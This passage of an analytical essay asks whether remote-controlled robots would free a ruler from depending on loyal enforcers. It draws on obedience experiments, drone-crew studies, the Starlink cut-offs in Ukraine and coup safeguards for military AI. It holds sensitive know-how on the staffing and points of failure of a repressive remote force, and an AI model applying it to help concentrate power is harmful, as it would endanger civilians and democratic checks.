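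Abraham Rutchick and colleagues studied killing by giving people a machine that appeared to kill ladybirds but did not. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, people tried to kill more ladybirds when they operated the machine remotely than when they were in the same room as it. It made no significant difference whether they believed the machine was in another room or another state. Harming people is very different from killing ladybirds, but if the result holds, a ruler's operators would be about as willing to harm people from a nearby room as from the capital.

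### What a volunteer can't show

Milgram's volunteers came for about an hour, could leave without losing a job, and had no reason to dislike the learner. A ruler would select his operators, pay them well and tell them that the people on the screen are criminals. This should make them more obedient at any distance, so distance would add less. The police who cleared the Pearl Roundabout in Bahrain, for example, obeyed at close range.

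Laboratory experiments also can't show whether an operator who obeys once would still obey after a year of doing the same work every day. He might get used to it, or he might slowly come to hate it.

Soldiers also face worse consequences for refusing than volunteers did. A volunteer who stopped had to endure an awkward conversation, whereas a soldier may face prison. Experiments can therefore suggest whether distance makes people more or less likely to obey, but the percentages in the table can't be used to predict how many operators would refuse.

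### Distress among drone crews

Drone crews are the closest real counterpart to the people who would operate a ruler's robots, and researchers have studied their health much more than their obedience. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, compared 2,856 operators with about 676,000 other enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014. Clinicians diagnosed the disorder in 3.26 per cent of the operators and 6.87 per cent of the others. After adjustment for age, recent deployment and other differences, the operators' risk was still 34 per cent lower.

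Nelson and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure through a screen may dull the emotional effect, that the Army may pick sturdier people for the job, or that operators may play down their symptoms to keep working. Their data cover about two and a half years per soldier, so they don't include illness that appears later.

The Air Force evidence is more mixed. Between 2003 and 2019, drone pilots were diagnosed with mental or behavioural problems less than half as often as other Air Force personnel, after adjustment for age and similar factors. But pilots lose their flying status, at least for a time, after such a diagnosis, so they have a reason to hide symptoms. The sensor operators and intelligence coordinators who work with them had about the same overall rate of diagnosis as other personnel, but a 32 per cent higher rate of PTSD.

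In a survey of 1,084 Air Force drone operators, 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. In a later survey, the share was 6.15 per cent, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). Operators were more likely to meet the criteria if they had been through more events in which bystanders died and if they felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death, so working through a screen evidently doesn't stop people from feeling responsible.

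Watching a person for a long time may even strengthen the feeling. Seth Norrholm, who teaches psychiatry at Wayne State University, told Army Times (*DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots*, 2026) that crews may follow someone for weeks or months, see him play football and eat with others, and then be ordered to kill him. A research review led by Norrholm found more psychiatric symptoms in remote crews than in the crews of ordinary military aircraft. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to compare the two groups itself and report by December 2026.

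A participant in one of GAO's focus groups made a similar comparison, saying that F-16 pilots drop their bombs and go, while a drone crew is there for 20 hours and then has to look at body parts on the ground. GAO held 14 such groups at three bases, so the results can't be generalized to all crews. Participants in 13 of the groups said that witnessing or causing violence does psychological harm. In 12, they said it was hard to get enough sleep, and their shifts changed every five to eight weeks.

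In ten of the groups, participants said that some crew members had not understood that the job involves killing. One complained that people learn this too late, only when their training on the Reaper begins. An Air Force study in 2010 had already noted that some candidates might turn the job down if they knew. The Air Force therefore has some crew members who would not have volunteered if they had known, and a ruler who recruited as vaguely would have them too.

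Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), doctors at Chinese military hospitals, argue in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* that remote crews suffer mainly from guilt, whereas soldiers in the field suffer mainly from fear. They think a screen may soften the immediate impact of killing but leave the operator to brood about it later. Their review is unreliable on numbers, since it credits Nelson and colleagues with a PTSD rate of 8.2 per cent that doesn't appear in Nelson's paper. But if they are right about the timing, the delay helps the ruler, because guilt felt after the shot can't prevent it, though he could still lose the operator.

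Studies of other countries' crews add little so far. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* covers 41 Israeli drone operators, 32 of them with wartime experience, but compares them only with one another. Ukrainian crews fight in their own country, as the operators working for a ruler would, but Russian forces hunt them near the front. It would therefore be hard to separate the effect of killing remotely from ordinary fear.

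All these studies measure distress, which is a poor indicator of refusal. The people in GAO's focus groups were exhausted and troubled, but they were still flying missions.

### Operators who spoke out or refused

Most American drone personnel who have objected in public did so after they left the job. Brandon Bryant, who worked the camera on Predator drones until 2011, told reporters he believed he had seen a child run into the path of a missile he was guiding. In November 2015 he and three other former airmen wrote to President Obama that drone strikes were killing innocent people and feeding terrorism.

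Daniel Hale, an Air Force intelligence analyst, helped locate targets in Afghanistan and later leaked secret documents about drone strikes to a journalist. In 2021 a federal judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. Both men had done their jobs while in uniform. Their protests embarrassed the government but didn't leave any drone without a crew.

Some Israelis refused while they were still liable for duty. In September 2003, 27 air force pilots, many of them reservists or retired, said they would not bomb populated areas in the Palestinian territories. The air force grounded those who were still flying. In September 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, the army's eavesdropping unit, said they would no longer help spy on Palestinians. They objected that the unit collected private details about innocent people, which the state could use to pressure those people into informing. The army dismissed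 the reservists a few months later.

The eavesdroppers are the best parallel for a ruler's operators. They worked in safety, far from the people they listened to, and helped to control a civilian population, though not their own. Distance and safety did not prevent 43 of them from refusing. But the unit reportedly had about 5,000 members, so they were less than 1 per cent of it, and it carried on without them.

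The pilots and the eavesdroppers also refused together, by letter, and away from their posts. Quieter refusals rarely become public. An operator who asks for a transfer, or says his video feed froze, gives reporters nothing to write about, and armies have little reason to publish how often this happens.

### Familiar faces and strangers

Enforcers who face a crowd may stop because they are afraid of it, or because they talk to people in it and recognise some of them. Remote control removes the danger and most of the contact. Fear can also make soldiers shoot, so remote operators might fire less often in panic, and would have less excuse when they did fire.

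Close video and long watching can restore some of the contact lost at a distance, but most of a ruler's operators would not have the time. A Reaper drone crew may watch one man for weeks. An operator at a checkpoint sees each person for half a minute, and one facing a riot sees hundreds of strangers at once. An operator running several robots watches nobody for long. Familiarity would mainly trouble operators who watch particular homes and people, and even they might only report what they saw for someone else to act on.

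On balance, the evidence suggests that distance makes people easier to command. Experiments with different designs have found effects in this direction, and drone crews have mostly kept working despite their distress. The size of the effect is much less certain. Moving the learner out of the room reduced the number of Milgram's volunteers who stopped from 24 in 40 to 15 in 40. If distance cut refusals by the same proportion in a force of 2,000 operators, of whom 200 would refuse a certain order face to face, 125 would refuse it remotely. That would help a ruler, but he would still have to plan for refusals.

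No study has measured how often remote operators refuse orders to repress people in their own country. American drone crews are a weak guide because they have mostly killed foreigners. Milgram's small, little-known experiment with friends and relatives may be a better one. The learner sat in the next room, as in the usual version with strangers, yet only 3 of the 20 volunteers continued to the maximum shock. Being in a separate room seems to have done little to make people obey when they knew the learner, and an operator who recognised his own street on the screen would also know the people he was ordered to repress.

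## Who else can stop a remote force

Even if every operator obeyed, other people could stop a ruler's robots. Someone has to run the network, write the software, supply the parts, charge and repair the machines, and guard the control rooms. Each of these groups could withhold something the robots need, but operator-to-machine ratios leave them out.

### The staff behind 1,000 posts

With one operator for every five robots, a ruler needs 960 operators to hold 1,000 posts, with 200 on duty at a time. If they work in four control rooms with ten guards on duty in each, the guard positions require 192 people. Repair and charging crews would add between 200 and 1,000 people at the rate estimated for Waymo's depots. Keeping 20 network engineers on duty around the clock requires 96 people, and the software might need a team of 50. The last two figures are guesses, but doubling both would add only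 146 people.

The whole staff comes to between about 1,500 and 2,300 people, compared with 4,800 guards. Remote control still cuts the force by at least half, but 36 to 58 per cent of the remaining people are not operators. The table gives rough estimates of what each group could do.

| Group | What it could withhold | How soon robots would stop | How easily a ruler could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
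| Network or satellite company | The link | At once | Hard for satellites, easier for cables at home |
| Software supplier | Access codes, servers, updates | At once if the robots need its servers, otherwise slowly | Months or years |
| Manufacturer | New robots and spare parts | Weeks or months | Depends on whether anyone else makes the parts |
| Technicians | Charging, repair, recovery | Hours for batteries, weeks for repairs | Days for simple jobs, much longer for electronics |
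| Control-room guards | Entry to the room | At once | Quickly, if he has other people he trusts |

The groups also differ in how many people have to act together. If 20 of 1,000 technicians stay home, the others can cover for them, but one network engineer with the right password might cut off every robot in the country.

### How SpaceX cut off Russian troops

The war in Ukraine is the best-documented case of a private company controlling the link to remote machines. SpaceX, the American company that Elon Musk runs, owns the Starlink satellite network. Starlink is the Ukrainian army's standard way to drive ground robots remotely, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*.

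Russian troops used Starlink too, although SpaceX has never officially sold it in Russia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes reports that terminals came through third countries and that front men registered them. By the end of 2025, Russian units were mounting terminals on attack drones. On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly guided through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region, killing six people.

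According to The Insider's *No connection*, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government imposed two restrictions within days. The first blocked any terminal moving faster than about 90 km/h, which stopped most of the drones. Ukraine then drew up a "white list" of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest. Russian terminals failed along the front on 5 February.

Ukrainian officials called the effect of the Starlink cut-off a catastrophe for Russia, and Russian military bloggers were nearly as pessimistic. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* quotes one blogger who wrote that there was no alternative of the same quality. Some pro-Russian sources also reported trouble supplying the front with ground robots. Russia's deputy defence minister denied that the cut-off had affected its drone units.

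The effect on the fighting is less clear. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so the fall was mostly a return to normal after one violent day. It also began three days before the terminals failed in large numbers, though a BBC report reprinted in The Star (2026) dates the cut-off to 1 February. In the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, one Ukrainian commander said the Russian assaults had slowed, while the chief of staff of the Azov Corps had noticed no change.

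Russia found partial substitutes quickly. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) reports that on 9 February a Ukrainian defence adviser announced that Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own satellites. Russian units also made more use of mesh networks to guide drones. Ukrainian military intelligence, which has an interest in belittling the replacement, told RBC-Ukraine that Russia had too few satellites to cover the whole front and that connections were often unstable. Some soldiers went back to radio sets and field telephones. Infantry can still fight using telephones, but telephones can't be used to drive robots.

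The white list also cut off some Ukrainian units that had not registered their terminals, and at first officials updated it only once a day. A ruler could use such a list to disconnect a control room that turned against him, but whoever kept the list could disconnect control rooms too.

### How Ukraine lost its own links

Ukraine's faster drones used Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which was exempt from Starlink's speed limit. On the night of 14 October 2026 the exemption stopped working. Drones worth millions of dollars lost their connections above 160 km/h and drifted until they crashed, according to *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, an *Economist* article reprinted in *Hindustan Times*.

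Starlink's speed limit changed from day to day. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that it fell to between 60 and 80 km/h on the second day and rose again on the third. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says that units lost contact at speeds ranging from 72 to 161 km/h, and that nobody had warned them.

By 24 October connections were stable above 400 km/h. In November the limit returned over Russian-occupied land and along the front, and was still in force over occupied land at the start of December. Ukraine's interceptor drones could no longer catch Russian jet-powered drones there and had to wait for them to reach Ukrainian-controlled territory.

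The 160 km/h limit doesn't affect ground robots, which are much slower, and they completed a record number of missions in the month the limit began. But SpaceX can restrict them in other ways. In 2022 it set geographical limits around Crimea, and Ukrainian naval drones lost their connections there. A company that can restrict a link by speed, place or user could stop a ruler's robots around one square while leaving them working at every gate in the country.

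It is still unclear who ordered the October restrictions. SpaceX first told Ukrainian officers that the cause was a technical error. Musk then said that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms of service by using it for attacks, and that the "loophole was closed", according to Mint's *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal after week-long disruption*. He also said that the US government controls Starshield. Cook (2026) reports in *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* that when the limits returned in November, SpaceX denied having changed anything.

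The American accounts conflict as well. *Ukraine's Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption* (Blann and Morton, 2026) reports that President Trump said he had not given the order and that his secretaries of state and defence denied any involvement, but that Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk. Reuters' sources traced the order to the White House, while CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* attributes it to Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. An American official told *The Economist* that the decision had bypassed the defence department, and that SpaceX partly restored the service only after the department sent it a notice of non-compliance.

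Some Ukrainians think the purpose was to force concessions in peace talks. The November slowdown came while American envoys were meeting Vladimir Putin (Ravid, 2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*), but the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

LB.ua's *Швидкість Starlink для окупованої території України залишається обмеженою* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that President Zelensky compared asking the two sides to ping-pong because each blamed the other. Voice of America's *Рубіо* reports that a NATO official also could not tell who was responsible. The contract is also in dispute. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in December that the Starshield contracts were not yet final, while Militarnyi cites a report that Germany is paying for one that runs until April 2027.

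Whoever gave the order, a few people abroad stopped the drones without any Ukrainian pilot refusing to fly, and Ukraine could neither overrule those people nor quickly replace them. Its drone units are switching to relays that pass signals from drone to drone, which makes missions more complicated. Ukraine is also working with partners on its own satellites, but these are probably years away. By comparison, SpaceX has launched about 11,000 Starlink satellites since 2019, according to the Czech-language ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*.

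### Networks at home

A ruler who polices his own cities can avoid most of this risk. He can connect fixed posts by cable and patrols by mobile masts, and the companies that own the cables and masts have offices and staff within his reach. When Egypt's government ordered mobile and internet companies to cut their service during the uprising of January 2011, they complied. He could also take over a company that refused, though he would still need its engineers.

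If a ruler shut down the mobile network to stop protesters from organising, as Iran's government did with the internet in January 2026, he would also lose contact with any robots that relied on it, unless he had built a separate network or the masts could admit only approved devices. Someone would have to prepare either system in advance and run it during the uprising.

If a ruler hired operators abroad, a foreign government could close their remote centre or demand its recordings. Senator Markey's office points out that remote centres outside the United States may be subject to foreign laws.

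The risk from satellite companies is therefore greatest for a ruler who wants to hold remote countryside, or whose own ground network is poor.

### Parts and repairs

Ukraine's robot units also depend on manufacturers, though a supply failure would take longer to affect them. Relying on one or two makers leaves a unit exposed if a Russian missile hits the factory or parts don't arrive from China, but buying from many can make it hard to keep spare parts for every model. The official marketplace offers about 33 models, but soldiers put the number in use closer to 200. The 93rd Brigade limits itself to ten at most and relies mainly on two.

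Buying from many firms requires better technicians. Engineers often have to add cameras and a Starlink terminal to each new robot. Andrei Kushniarou, a battalion commander, told Euromaidan Press that working with a dozen systems takes really good specialists. A ruler who spreads his orders among manufacturers to protect himself from them therefore depends more on his technicians.

Robot repairs in Ukraine take from a week to a month. The maker of the Ravlyk robot replaces wheels at its own expense because the official route is slow. Its financial director said units find it harder to buy a second battery than a new robot, because buying a battery requires several layers of military permission.

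If a ruler's technicians went on strike, his robots would stop gradually. Suppose he has 1,000 robots, and 2 per cent of those still working break down each day with nobody to repair them. About 180 are out of action after ten days and 450 after a month. A strike therefore gives the ruler time to bargain or find replacements, which a cut link does not. Robots that run on batteries, however, would stop within hours unless they could recharge themselves.

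### Shared software and captured control rooms

A software supplier can stop a remote force faster than a factory can. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they reportedly found that someone had locked it remotely. A ruler can demand software that works without the supplier's servers, but then he needs his own programmers to maintain it.

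Software also creates risks that nobody on the ruler's staff intends. Two guards at different gates rarely make the same mistake at the same moment, but 1,000 robots running the same software share every flaw in it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An intruder who found a flaw in the robots' software could disable many of them at once. He would not need to control them, because stopping them would leave the gates unguarded.

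Using several kinds of robot limits the damage from a flaw in any one of them. If a ruler has five models, 200 of each, a flaw in one model stops a fifth of his force. But the 93rd Brigade has designed a universal control board for its robots. Shared electronics make repairs easier, but a flaw in the board could affect every model.

A captured control room is more dangerous than a failed one, because whoever holds it can give orders. If each of four rooms can reach only its own 250 robots, an attacker who captures one room controls only those 250. Operators handle busy periods much better when any of them can take any call, but that arrangement may let one captured room command all 1,000 robots.

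A control room's guards are the people best placed to capture it, since they are already armed and inside. They could lock the operators out or make them work for someone else. Niger's presidential guard similarly turned on the president it protected. Disloyal guards are easy to replace before they take the room, but very hard to replace afterward.

### Opponents with drones of their own

A ruler's robots may also lose their advantage if opponents have machines of their own. In Radio Free Asia's *Despots face a security rethink in the age of drones*, the columnist David Hutt argues that no state can monopolise drones. Rebels in Myanmar pay about $1,500 for a long-range armed drone, half the price of a second-hand assault rifle there. The country's military paid $400 million for six Russian fighter jets, enough to buy more than 260,000 such drones.

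A small remote force gives drones good targets. The attackers at the Gaza fence used drones against cameras and guns. Masts and charging depots are no better protected. In Ukraine, Russian drone units hunt both ground robots and the positions of Ukrainian drone operators, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

Hutt's article is an opinion piece, and it is hard to generalise from Myanmar. The rebels there hold territory where they can build and launch drones, while opponents in a city under tight police control would have to hide workshops and smuggle in parts. Myanmar's army has also begun to copy the rebels' methods. Hutt mentions that Cambodia's Hun Sen claimed in 2025 to have uncovered a plot to kill him with drones, but some people suspected he had invented it to justify a new law against his opponents. Cheap drones probably matter most once a revolt has become a civil war.

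### Safeguards a ruler could remove

The obstacles described so far could stop a remote force by accident or through somebody's refusal, but governments could also build in checks on purpose. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that governments buy such systems from several suppliers. It wrote these proposals for democracies and for more autonomous machines, but they apply to remote-controlled robots too.

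Limiting how many robots one person can command would require dividing them among several commanders. An elected leader who wanted to seize power could appoint friends to all of these posts, or order engineers to connect the control rooms. Engineers could do this quickly if the rooms differed only in their passwords. If the rooms used separate networks and equipment, the leader would need many more people to help, and the work would take long enough for others to find out.

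Having several suppliers protects a government from any one of them. If Ukraine had bought links from three companies, SpaceX's limits would have done less harm. But it also makes it harder for one supplier to stop a ruler. A sole supplier that refused to help with a coup could disable the whole force, while one of four equal suppliers could disable only a quarter of it. Using several suppliers therefore works best as a safeguard against a company that wants to seize power, and may even help a leader who wants to do so.

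Requiring two people to approve each use of force would make refusal more likely. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one will. The rule would also require more staff, which would reduce the labour saved by remote control. However, a rule for operators doesn't bind the person who gives them orders. Two officers in a launch centre must act together to fire an American land-based nuclear missile, but the president can order the launch alone.

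The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a street, before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and migration authorities, and the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. These exceptions apply to the agencies a ruler would use to control a population.

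Logs that outsiders can read would show who gave an order, though they would not stop it. Such a record matters in disputes like the one over Starshield, where nobody had established, seven weeks after the first restrictions, who was responsible. Democratic senators have told Musk to keep all records about the restrictions. A log would be more reliable if a court or parliament received its own copy as each order was given. A ruler could stop sending the copies, but the recipients would notice. That helps only while they still have the power to respond.

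Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that some are harder to remove, including government oversight and terms of service that the supplier enforces by technical means. It also suggests that leaders may never consider a coup if they see no clear opportunity. This reasoning applies best to a democracy, where a leader would have to break the rules while courts, legislators and soldiers could still resist. A dictator who already controls all three can leave the safeguards out.

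If Musk's explanation is true, the supplier used technical limits on Ukraine's drones to enforce its terms. The limits took effect overnight, and Ukraine could not remove them. But they also weakened its defence against drones that were hitting its cities. A government that accepted such terms as protection against its own future leaders would have to trust the supplier to enforce them only against a coup.
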